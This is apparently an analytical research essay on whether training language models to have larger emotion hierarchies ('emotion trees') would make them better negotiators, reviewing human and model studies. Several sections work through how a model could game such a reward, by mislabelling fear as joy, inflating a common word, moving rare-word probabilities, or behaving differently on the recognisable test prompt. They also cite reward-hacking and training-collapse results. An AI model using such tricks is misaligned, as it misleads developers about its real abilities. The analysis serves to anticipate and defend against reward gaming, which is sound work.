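This would test the value of the information. To test the skill, researchers could train one copy of a model to predict emotions and train another copy for equally long on an unrelated prediction task. Both copies would then sell to the same customers, preferably humans. If Assumption 3 is correct, the copy trained to predict emotions should do better.

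### Social training and surprise

The 2026 paper has one result that connects negotiation with emotion recognition. Okawa and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B, a small model from Mistral AI, with a version that other researchers had trained on social tasks, including negotiation and persuasion. That training used self-reinforcement, in which a model learns from its own more successful conversations. The trained version recognised surprise 33.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the base model, but its accuracy on the other five groups of emotions was almost the same. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.011) in a McNemar test, which uses only the scenarios that one version got right and the other got wrong.

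Not many scenarios lie behind this. Only 3 of the 135 emotion words belong to the surprise group, and 20 scenarios for each word make 60, so the percentages correspond to 12 and 20 correct answers. The published test statistic of 6.40 then fits only one possibility, which is that the trained version gained nine scenarios and lost one:

$$\frac{(9-1)^2}{9+1} = 6.4$$

An exact version of the test, which is more reliable with such small numbers, gives p = 0.02. That is still significant if surprise was the only emotion tested, and Okawa and colleagues do present it as their hypothesis. It would not be significant after correcting for the six groups examined.

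Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model in response to prediction errors, and that surprise is a reaction to a prediction error. The comparison can't test this because it doesn't include a version trained by reinforcement learning on a non-social task, such as arithmetic. The trained model may simply have had more practice with conversations in which someone was surprised.

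The result concerns the effect of social training on emotion recognition, but the tree reward depends on better emotion recognition improving social skills. If the training did make Mistral-7B a better negotiator, which Okawa and colleagues did not measure, it did so while barely improving the model's recognition of love, joy, anger, sadness or fear. This counts mildly against assumption 3, because if poor emotion recognition had been holding the model back, learning to negotiate should have improved its recognition of more emotions.

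### Knowing and acting

Assumption 3 also requires a model to use what it knows about its counterpart. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined this step in three mid-sized models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they played games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model must infer from earlier rounds. The other games were a version of poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word.

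The researchers used probes to read the models' estimates of the hidden facts from their activations. In the A-or-B game these estimates were good, and a player who made the best reply to them would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. For Llama, playing this way would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement, so the model had nearly all the information it needed but did not make full use of it.

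Sobotka and colleagues then changed the models' estimates by adding the probe's direction to the activations. They checked whether the models' choices moved towards the ones they made when the new estimate was true. In the A-or-B game, this happened in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance, but in poker gpt-oss stayed at about chance. The models' choices also didn't shift in The Chameleon, though the method for reading and changing their estimates was weaker there.

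Stating the estimates in the prompt affected the models' choices much more, but did not consistently increase their earnings. In the acorn test proposed above, a seller might likewise react strongly to learning that a customer is angry and still not get a better price.

The models also got worse at revising their estimates as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each revision with the one that probability theory prescribes, and their measure fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by turn 3 of the other two games. This would be a handicap in a negotiation, where the other side's mood can change several times.

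These estimates were about strategies, cards and secret words, not emotions. In the A-or-B game, the models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. A stronger model with room to reason may use more of its knowledge to choose good moves. But the results show that a model can represent its opponent well and still play badly, so a developer can't count on better emotional understanding alone to improve a model's bargaining.

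A model's language can also change more than its behaviour. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found directions in the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, that correspond to traits such as altruism and forgiveness. They strengthened these directions while the model played economic games. The model's words and choices often changed together. When it could share $100 with another player, for instance, strengthening altruism increased its average gift from $15 to as much as $55.

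In another game, the model had cost the other player $100 and had to decide how much to pay back. The strongest setting tripled the altruism ratings that GPT-4.1-mini gave the model's answers, but the payments rose by only 50%. When Sun and Zhang strengthened forgiveness in a game with a player who had betrayed the model before, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, so its language was a misleading guide to its behaviour. Answers became less coherent at the strongest settings, so some of the mismatch between words and payments may be a side effect of the method.

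Persuasion may also need less insight into the other party than assumption 3 supposes, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what somebody else believes, wants or feels, and planning with it means choosing what to say on that basis. A clear, well-informed argument can change people's minds without being adapted to their mood.

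### What accurate emotion reading does for people

Psychologists have studied the same question in human negotiators. They distinguish between claiming value, which means getting a larger share of whatever there is to divide, and creating value, which means finding a deal that is worth more to the two sides together. Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Your Counterpart*, tested both with 82 pairs of business students in Singapore, who negotiated the sale of a shipment of industrial light bulbs. On price, one side's gain was the other's loss. Two other issues allowed a trade, because installation mattered more to the buyer and quick payment mattered more to the seller:

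| Agreement on the two issues | Value to buyer | Value to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Full installation, payment in one week | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Limited installation, payment in two weeks | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| No installation, payment in three weeks | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Splitting the difference on both issues looks fair but costs each side $17,500. The students saw only their own figures, so they had to discover the trade from the other person's words and reactions.

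Two weeks later the students named the emotions in 42 photographs of faces. Pairs whose seller did well on this test had reached deals with a higher total value (a standardised effect of 0.30). These sellers may also have claimed a larger share (0.22, p = 0.06). The buyer's score made no clear difference to either result. Out of a possible $250,000, deals averaged $242,500 when both students were good at reading faces and $221,988 when neither was. Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that sellers benefited more because they tend to make the offers and can adjust them to what they notice, while buyers mostly accept or refuse.

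The effects are modest. Across all 164 students, buyers and sellers combined, test scores had almost no correlation with earnings (0.06). Elfenbein and colleagues also pooled 18 earlier studies of emotion recognition and performance at work, with 1,232 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.20. Emotion recognition therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in performance (0.20 squared). Most of those studies measured performance by other people's ratings, which may partly reflect how likeable a person is.

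In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) had 65 pairs in Switzerland, mostly students, negotiate an eight-issue job contract as recruiter and employee, and paid them according to the results. The emotion test was more lifelike than the one in Singapore, with 83 short video clips that included voices and gestures. Recruiters who did well on it reached agreements with a higher total value, as the sellers in Singapore had, but here only the employees earned more as a result. Employees also found these recruiters more cooperative and likeable. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the business students in Singapore, who negotiated as part of a management course, may have cared more about their own gains.

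They also tested whether general intelligence, the rival explanation for the acorn sale, could explain the results. It could not, because scores on a reasoning test were unrelated to the total value or to what each person earned. Among language models, though, emotional skill could still simply reflect general intelligence, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini probably differ much more in general ability than the Swiss students did from one another.

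Schlegel later ran a training experiment, described in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), to test whether emotion recognition improves negotiation. About half of 83 pairs took a 45-minute computer course on recognising 14 emotions, and the others learned to recognise 14 types of cloud. Each pair then negotiated a job contract. The pairs who had studied emotions ended up with more equal scores and rated themselves and each other as less competitive. Observers who watched recordings of the negotiations also saw less forceful behaviour in these pairs.

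This is the best evidence that teaching people to recognise emotions changes how they negotiate. However, both members of each pair took the same course, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one side reads emotions well, as when a customer faces a specially trained model. A developer who wants a model to get high prices also wouldn't want more equal scores.

Counterparts seem to benefit in other ways too. In *Emotional intelligence and counterpart mood induction in a negotiation*, two studies found that negotiators who understood emotion well left the other side more satisfied with the outcome. In the second study, the other side also liked them more and was keener to negotiate with them again. *Negotiators’ emotion perception and value-claiming under different incentives* found that whether perceptive negotiators claimed more for themselves depended on the incentives. However,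 the negotiators had rated their own perception of emotion, which people may not judge very accurately.

Reviewers have drawn slightly different conclusions from this research, but they are compatible because an effect can be both real and small. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled the available studies and found that emotional intelligence and cognitive ability both predicted negotiation results, more strongly in the field than in the laboratory. They rejected a long-standing view that differences between individuals hardly matter in negotiation. In *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein (2021) described the evidence on these differences as "relatively weak" and argued for studying both negotiators together.

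Negotiators may win more concessions by showing emotion than by reading it. Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues combined 64 studies in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation* and found that negotiators who express negative emotions generally get more concessions. A model can write that it is disappointed with an offer without a large emotion tree.

The evidence from people is therefore strongest for creating value, which the acorn sale could not measure. The sale recorded only the price, and every extra dollar for the seller came from the customer. A negotiation over several issues, like the one with the light bulbs, would test assumption 3 better. It would also show whether a model with better emotional understanding finds better deals for both sides or only takes more from the other side.

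The human result closest to the tree reward comes from another test that Schlegel and colleagues used, which measures knowledge of how emotions relate to situations. An emotion tree is more like this knowledge than like the ability to read a face. Recruiters who did well on this test also reached agreements with a higher total value, and there was some sign that their scores improved the prediction of that value even after the researchers accounted for the video test (p = 0.06). Abstract knowledge of emotions may therefore help somewhat in a negotiation. But the recruiters also had at least 18 years of practice in applying that knowledge to other people, which a reward for tree size would not provide.

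## How a reward for larger emotion trees could be built and gamed

Assumption 2 is that training a model to have a larger emotion tree would improve its understanding of emotion. Nobody seems to have tried this, so the evidence has to come from how the tree is calculated and from experiments with similar rewards. To train a model this way, a developer would first have to find a way to turn tree size into a training signal.

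### A score for the whole model

Reinforcement learning normally scores one piece of text at a time. To train a negotiator, a developer might have the model write several replies to the same offer, score each by the price it leads to, and make the higher-scoring replies more likely. Tree size doesn't fit this procedure because it describes the model's behaviour over 5,000 sentences, so it is the same whichever reply the model has just written.

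The obvious design, adding tree size to the price as a bonus, would have no effect because every reply would receive the same bonus. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each reply by comparing its reward with the average of its group. If three replies lead to prices of $10, $14 and $18, they score −4, 0 and +4 (before a rescaling that doesn't matter here). If the model's tree adds a bonus of 50 to each reward, the rewards become 60, 64 and 68 and the average becomes 64, so the scores stay the same.

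A developer could instead compare whole models. The method that needs the least computing is to draw a tree for each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and keep the one with the largest tree. Each tree takes 5,000 short runs of the model, with no text to generate. The weakness of this method is that it adds nothing the other training didn't already produce. It is also the safest design, because no copy was trained to have a large tree, so any link between tree size and ability in ordinary models may still hold. Even so, a developer who used this rule to choose between Llama 70B and 405B would pick the model whose tree matches the human emotion wheel less well.

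Evolution strategies turn this kind of selection into training. The algorithm makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, scores every copy, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $Z_i$ is how far that copy's score lies above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The score can be any measure of the whole model, including the size of its tree. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 copies were enough for models with up to 8 billion parameters, although earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 10% to 60.5%, while the best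 reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%. With 30 copies and 5,000 sentences, each update to enlarge a tree would take 150,000 short runs. This is practical for a small model but would take a lot of compute for one the size of Llama 405B.

Qiu and colleagues also found that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking. They attribute this to the method optimising a whole neighbourhood of models, so a trick that depends on exact parameter values stops working when noise disturbs them. But a crude trick may survive the noise. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used evolution strategies to improve models' awareness of what they know. Each copy answered trivia questions and separately stated whether it knew the answers. If the reward had been for agreement between the two, a copy could easily have earned it by answering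 every question wrongly and claiming ignorance each time.

Park and colleagues therefore rewarded correct answers too. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate self-assessment. Under this reward, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, and its score on a standard index of self-knowledge rose from 0.29 to 1.02. This fix required an answer key, which the tree algorithm does not use.

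### Smoothing the tree

Most training relies on gradients, which describe how a score responds to a tiny change in each parameter. Tree size has no useful gradient because each link either passes the threshold or doesn't, so a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves every link as it was. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *AffectGPT-RL* with a score based on emotion wheels. They could solve it with reinforcement learning because each score belonged to a single answer about a single video.

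For a tree, a developer would have to replace each yes-or-no link with a gradual one. One possibility is

$$w_{ab} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{C_{ab}/S_a - t}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the rise is. The direction condition would need a similar factor. In the worked example with three emotion words, joy given fear was 0.20 and the threshold was 0.3, so there was no link. With $\tau$ = 0.05, the same pair counts as 0.12 of a link, and training can increase that number by making the model predict joy and fear together more often. The smoothing that makes training possible also gives partial credit for links that shouldn't exist.

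The gradient itself shows what such training would ignore. Write $R$ for the smoothed tree size and $G_{ab}$ for how strongly it responds to the entry $C_{ab}$ of the matching matrix. The effect of raising word $a$ after sentence $n$ is then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial Y_{na}} = \sum_b (G_{ab} + G_{ba})\,Y_{nb}$$

Everything on the right comes from the model's own probabilities, and the correct emotion is not an input. If the sentence describes a funeral, whether "joy" becomes more or less probable depends on which other emotion words the model already predicts there and on how those words are linked elsewhere.

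A developer could add this objective to a reward for negotiating, but would have to choose its weight. Too little weight would barely change the tree, and too much might make the model neglect the negotiation. Adding objectives can also make results worse. Lian and colleagues got better results from rewarding only accuracy and correct format than from using all five of their rewards, which they attributed to interference between the rewards. Each update would need about two passes over the 5,000 sentences, one to compute the matrix and one to adjust the model. Using fewer sentences would take less compute but give a noisier tree.

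### Turning fear into a kind of joy

The worked example is small enough to show how the reward could go up while understanding gets worse. In the original version, the model gave "The roller coaster tipped over the edge" probabilities of 0.1 for joy, 0 for optimism and 0.9 for fear. Suppose training changes these to 0.6, 0 and 0.4 and leaves the other three sentences alone. The entry for joy and fear becomes

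0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.37

Fear's row sum falls to 0.60, so joy given fear is 0.37 / 0.60 = 0.62. Joy's row sum is now 2.80, so fear given joy is 0.13. Describing a frightening sentence as joyful has therefore made fear a child of joy, which doubles the total path length from 1 to 2 and raises the model's reward.

After the change, joy and fear have the same entry as joy and optimism (0.37), and fear and optimism have the same row sum (0.60). The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the sensible link between joy and optimism from the absurd one between joy and fear.

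A much smaller change would also be enough:

| Joy, optimism and fear after the roller-coaster sentence | Joy given fear | Most likely word | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.20 | Fear | 1 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 0.33 | Fear | 2 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.62 | Joy | 2 |

In the middle row, the model still names the right emotion with considerable confidence. A developer who checked only its answers would see a larger tree and no loss of accuracy.

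This weakness of proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. How badly this can go depends on how far the target is from what people want, and for trees the two are far apart. The largest possible tree on 135 words is a single chain, in which each word is a kind of the next. Its total path length is 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 134 = 9,045. A tidy human hierarchy might have six basic emotions at the top, 25 narrower categories below them and the other 104 words at the bottom. Its total would be 25 + 2 × 104 = 233, under 3% of the maximum.

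At a threshold of 0.3, a model might not be able to produce the full chain. But a reward that rises with tree size would keep rising well after the tree had grown past any hierarchy people would recognise. Under the alternative definition in the Okawa paper's appendix, which adds up only the depths of the leaves, a different absurd tree scores highest. It is a chain of about half the words with all the others hanging from its end, and it scores 67 × 68 = 4,556.

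### Checks and what gets past them

Giving extra probability to a general word is probably the easiest way to enlarge a tree. Suppose a model always gave "joy" 31% of the probability that goes to emotion words, and divided the rest in the same proportions as before. Joy would then pass the 0.3 threshold for every other word. As long as no other word was more common overall, the tree would treat all 134 other words as kinds of joy, and the total path length would be at least 134. Fear would still get about 0.6 in a sentence where it used to get 0.9, so the most likely word would often stay the same.

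A developer could check for gaming by measuring the model's accuracy on sentences that people have labelled. Llama 405B usually found the right one of the six emotion families but rarely the exact word. Scoring only the family would miss any reshuffling within it, such as among the 37 sadness words. A better check would use the probability the model gives to the correct word, which would show a fall from 0.9 to 0.75 even when the answer stayed the same. But a developer with enough good labels to check the tree reward could reward accuracy directly and skip the tree.

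A developer could catch the leak to "joy" without labels by borrowing an idea from Park and colleagues. In their tests, the self-assessments of Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched its answers 91% of the time, mostly because it answered 93% of the questions correctly and reported knowing the answer 96% of the time. On an index that corrects for such high rates, it came last of three commercial models, though it had appeared best without the correction. For a tree, the developer could shuffle each word's probabilities among the sentences, draw a second tree from the shuffled table and subtract its size from that of the first. If "joy" gets 31% in every sentence, the shuffled tree is large too, and the subtraction removes most of the gain. The correction wouldn't catch a false link that depends on particular sentences, such as the one in the roller-coaster example.

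Rare words are harder to police. When the probabilities after each sentence add up to 1, the ratio in the link condition is

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{S_a} = \frac{\sum_n Y_{na}\,Y_{nb}}{\sum_n Y_{na}}$$

This is the average probability of word $b$, weighted by the probability of word $a$ after each sentence. If $a$ becomes a thousand times less likely after every sentence, the fraction stays the same, so a word that the model almost never predicts counts as much as a common one. Training could attach "dread" to "joy" by shifting the tiny probabilities of "dread" onto happy sentences, with no visible effect on the model's answers. Ignoring words below some minimum probability would help, though training might then push words to just above the minimum.

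A model could also increase its reward by inventing chains. A developer could guard against this by also rewarding agreement with a reference tree, such as Shaver's hierarchy, but agreement on broad groups would still let the model arrange the words within each group in any order. If it kept Shaver's six families perfectly apart and arranged each as a single chain, the total path length would be 1,859, compared with 129 if every word hung directly from the head of its family. The tree could make grief a kind of embarrassment and still pass a check on families. Requiring agreement on every parent and child would prevent this, but it would train the model to copy a hierarchy from 1987. It would also penalize any finer distinctions the model had discovered, which a larger tree is supposed to reveal.

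The model could also learn to recognize the test. Every sentence in the main experiment ends with "The emotion in this sentence is", a phrase that hardly occurs in negotiations. A model could learn to spread its probabilities in a way that produces a larger tree after this phrase and behave as before everywhere else. Developers can test for this with prompts and sentences that they keep out of training. In their robustness check, Okawa and colleagues describe only one change of wording, from "emotion" to "sentiment", on the two smaller Llama models. That is reasonable for a measurement, but it would be a weak safeguard for a reward. Even varied prompts might miss the problem, because they all ask for an emotion word, and a model could learn to treat such requests as a special case.

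The developer can make all these tricks less rewarding by keeping the original model and penalising the trained one for moving away from it. The penalty usually uses a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same. In the roller-coaster sentence, the crude change lowers the probability of fear from 0.9 to 0.4 and gives a divergence of 0.75. The subtle change lowers it to 0.75 and enlarges the tree just as much, but gives a divergence of only 0.09. Raising a rare word's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gives a divergence of about 0.001. A penalty large enough to prevent the tricks with small divergences would leave little room for real learning.

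None of these checks would show that the model had become better at talking to people, because it could pass all of them by improving at a word test. Limiting drift protects the model's conversation from damage but doesn't improve it. A developer would have to test whole conversations to see whether they had improved, and could then use the results as the reward.

### An emotion reward that a model did game

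In the closest experiment on emotion, Lian and colleagues compared the model's answers with human labels, a safeguard that the tree reward lacks. The model listed the emotions in short videos, in any words. The reward used emotion wheels to group synonyms, so that "joyful" could match "happy".

The model learned to give long lists of words, because synonyms didn't lower the score and every extra word was another chance to match a label. The team noticed this in the model's outputs and multiplied the reward by a penalty for long lists. They tried three penalties, which cut the reward for an eight-word list to 14%, 25% or 33% of its original value when the video had two correct labels. All three stopped the overlong lists. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, so the extra words had added less than one point. The strictest penalty also made the reward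 deteriorate during training.

The reward still improved recognition a good deal over the version without reinforcement learning. Gaming can therefore be manageable when the reward contains real information about the right answer. It also helped that each video came with a correct number of labels, so the team could tell when a list was too long, but nobody knows the correct size for an emotion tree.

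### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Rewards without an outside check have worked less well. Researchers have mostly tested them on mathematics, where a model is rewarded for being confident in its answer or for giving the same answer repeatedly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied several of these intrinsic rewards and proved a theorem about what training on them leads to.

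Their main case is majority voting. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer earns a reward of 1 whether or not it is right. If $p$ is the probability of that answer, the most a round of training can raise it to is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. With $\beta$ = 1, an answer that starts at 40% could rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time. He and colleagues prove that the probability nevertheless approaches 100%, provided that the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable. They call this sharpening, because training exaggerates whatever the model already preferred. If the preferred answer is wrong, the model becomes certain of a mistake.

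In their experiments, a small Qwen model trained on about 17,000 maths problems at first matched, and sometimes beat, one that learned from the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team varied the strength of the drift penalty and three other settings across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every combination eventually failed. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

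Each reward failed in a way that followed from its formula. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Every extra token makes the product smaller, so the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict and brings the average down, so the model repeated itself. A developer could likewise start from a tree reward's formula to work out how it would fail. The easiest tricks there involve common parents and rare children.

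Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse, while training on 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In one test with 32 problems, almost all the majority answers used for the reward were wrong, yet the model still improved on other maths tests. Since training can help even when the reward is inaccurate, a rise in scores after tree training wouldn't prove that the new tree was any good. Small sets are also less useful for a tree, since a few dozen sentences provide little information about 135 emotions.

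### Where the early gains came from

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, saw a similar rise and fall with three rewards for confidence. Most of their models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in the end to below where they had started. The team examined one model's answers to a set of 500 maths problems:

| Training step | Right answers in any format | Right answers in the required format | Answers in the wrong format |
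|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The paper gives 235 right answers at step 40, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the authors seem to have swapped the two totals. The model didn't get better at mathematics on either figure. By step 20 it had learned to format its answers properly, which a test that requires the format would count as 28 more correct answers, but by step 40 it was getting fewer problems right.

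There is good reason to distrust an early improvement on an emotion test, because a model trained for a larger tree might learn to answer with words from the list of 135 and so match more labels without recognising any more emotions. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little from the confidence rewards, and a developer who wanted a better negotiator would almost certainly start with one.

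Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. As training went on, most of their models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought. A model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics kept improving, perhaps because its confident answers were more often right.

### A more selective reward

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues reported a way to keep most of the early gains. They first showed that under a plain reward for average certainty, a small Qwen model's accuracy on a set of maths problems collapsed from 73.43% to zero between steps 30 and 80, while its certainty rose. In one example, a model had to add up the numbers that divide 284. It worked out that 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list, checked the list repeatedly, and gave a wrong answer with more certainty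 than it had given the right one earlier in training.

They also constructed a simple case in which this must happen. A model starts with an 80% chance of giving a common wrong answer, 19% of giving the right answer and 1% of giving a rare wrong answer. The reward is lowest for the common wrong answer, higher for the right answer and highest for the rare wrong answer. Training first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the right one, whose probability peaks at about 52%. Probability then shifts to the rare wrong answer, and the chance of a right answer falls towards zero even though the reward keeps rising.

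Trees could follow the same course. Disorganised predictions give a small tree, a sensible hierarchy a larger one, and invented chains the largest. A weak model might therefore benefit from the reward at first, as its predictions became more orderly, and lose the benefit later. Someone who stopped the experiment early would conclude that assumption 2 was true.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose requiring broader support for a reward. They rank the tokens in each answer by certainty and compare answers at ten levels of the ranking. An answer beats another if it is ahead on at least eight levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the answers it is compared with. Training skips short answers and any group in which all the rewards are equal.

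With this method, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75% midway through training to 71% at the end, compared with a fall from 69% to 25% under the plain reward. The small Qwen model's average over 12 tests rose from 39.2% to 45.3%, compared with 43.8% when it was trained with the correct answers. For a Llama model, training with the correct answers worked better. The results come from small models on maths and science problems, and the team offers no proof that the method stays stable. Still, the results show that a well-designed intrinsic reward can produce gains that last through a full training run.

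With evolution strategies, a tree reward could credit a copy of the model only if its tree was larger than most of its rivals' on at least eight of ten separate combinations of sentences, prompts and thresholds. This would filter out trees that were large by luck or under a single prompt, but not the tree of a model that gave extra probability to "joy" everywhere, because that tree would be larger on all ten.

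### How far the comparison with trees goes

Like these intrinsic rewards, the tree reward comes from the model's own probabilities and can rise when the answers get worse. It also has no easy substitute for an answer key. He and colleagues had better results when a model checked its own solutions to Countdown, where finding a calculation that makes the target number is hard but checking one is easy. Checking a guess about someone's emotions, such as whether a customer is anxious, is rarely easier than making it.

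The sharpening theorem, however, does not apply to trees. Zhang and colleagues prove that the confidence rewards they studied concentrate a model's probabilities. A larger tree requires probabilities spread over several words, so there is no reason to expect tree training to end in a single confident answer. Tree training also would not lead directly to short or repetitive text, because the model writes nothing while the algorithm measures its tree.

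The opposite fault, a model that hedges, is more likely. Splitting its probability between "annoyance" and "irritation" would do a negotiator little harm, but being unable to decide between fear and joy could do a lot. The early gains seen in mathematics may not carry over either, because they came largely from more decisive and better-presented answers, which a reward for spread-out probabilities would not encourage. If a developer added a confidence reward to balance the tree reward, a model could satisfy both by being confident in conversation and hedging only on the tree prompt.

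An experiment on one small model could test assumption 2. Researchers would train copies of it to produce larger and larger emotion trees. At each stage, they would measure how well the copies recognised emotions in text labelled by people, using prompts not used in training, and ask people whether the new parent-child pairs made sense. They would train other copies for just as long to enlarge the wine-aroma tree that Okawa and colleagues drew with the same algorithm. If the emotion-trained copies kept improving at recognising emotions and the wine-trained copies did not, that would be good evidence for the assumption. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would have little to do with emotion.

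## Taking the reward from a model's activations instead

A developer who wants to reward emotional understanding can use a probe or an emotion vector instead of a tree. Either can detect emotion in the model's activations while it processes an ordinary conversation, without a prompt that asks for an emotion word.

Taking the reward from activations removes the first obstacle to the tree reward, which was that every reply received the same bonus. In the earlier example, three replies lead to prices of $10, $14 and $18. If a probe for calmness gives them 3, 9 and 0 points, their rewards are 13, 23 and 18. The average is 18, so the replies score −5, +5 and 0. With this bonus, training would make the second reply more likely, although the third got a better price.

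Activations also allow a test of cause and effect. Nobody can turn up a model's emotion tree and watch what happens, because the tree only summarises thousands of predictions. But researchers can steer a model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it writes, as in the games where they strengthened altruism and forgiveness:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $v$ for the emotion vector (scaled to length 1), $m$ for the typical size of the activations and $\alpha$ for the strength of the steering. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the emotion. If steering changes the model's behavior, the representation probably has some influence on that behavior.

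### A reward for correcting mistakes

The most detailed example of such a reward concerns facts, not emotions. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it made. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and one of them also worked on the emotion tree.

Gemma first wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with access to web search, picked out about five million names, dates and other checkable claims, and checked each one twice. It judged 65% of them right and 23% wrong, and the rest remained unclear. Gemma then got each wrong claim back and had to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions.

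The team used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text and another estimates the chance that a claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction fixes the mistake and whether a retraction withdraws the right thing.

During reinforcement learning, the first pair of probes flagged likely mistakes. Gemma wrote 32 attempts to deal with each mistake, and the second pair of probes scored them. Good corrections could receive a higher reward than good retractions, because supplying the right fact is harder than admitting ignorance. Vague attempts received no reward, and unreadable ones were penalized.

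The program scored each attempt by feeding its text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which did not change during training, and applying the probe to that copy's activations. If the probe had read the activations of the model in training, that model could have raised its reward by changing how it represented its mistakes, without writing anything better. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score. However, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that the generated text is still open to optimisation, so a model may learn to satisfy the probe rather than achieve the aim.

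A tree reward can't use this safeguard, because the tree describes the model itself. A frozen copy's tree would stay the same size no matter how much the trained copy learned.

### Where the 58% came from

The trained system left 58% fewer false claims than the original model. To get this result, the team also used the probes after training, to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. In average numbers per answer, the reduction splits up like this:

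| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the mistakes that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest share came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing the answer. Once the text contained a few phrases like "actually, let me check that", the rest of the answer became more careful. It also contained slightly fewer claims overall (59 instead of 64).

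Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes during every answer. Even the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer errors when the team ran the probes on it and inserted its corrections, so training accounts for a little under half of the 58% reduction. A developer who trained a model and then used it without probes would get only the 10 points.

The result does show that activations can be a better source of reward than a model's stated opinion. The team also had Gemma grade its own attempts from 1 to 10. The untrained model resolved 34% of the mistakes that the probes had caught when the team picked the best of 256 attempts by probe score, but only 22% when they picked by its own grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on such grades had made the model's answers less accurate.

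The probes were also cheap to run. Scoring the first 300 training steps took 128 graphics processors about 12 hours and cost about $3,800. Having Gemini check the same 9.8 million attempts would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees. The $3,800 excludes the labels used to train the probes, which would cost very roughly $60,000 at the same search price. Labels can cost less. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a reward probe on a frozen model with 500 responses, which GPT-4o labelled for about $2.43.

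Prasad and colleagues looked for side effects and found few. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made as many claims per answer as it did before training, so it hadn't become more accurate by being vague. When Gemini compared answers that weren't labelled by model, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

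In about 3% of answers, the inserted corrections disrupted the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model began to discuss it, said it had never heard of it, and then alternated between the two.

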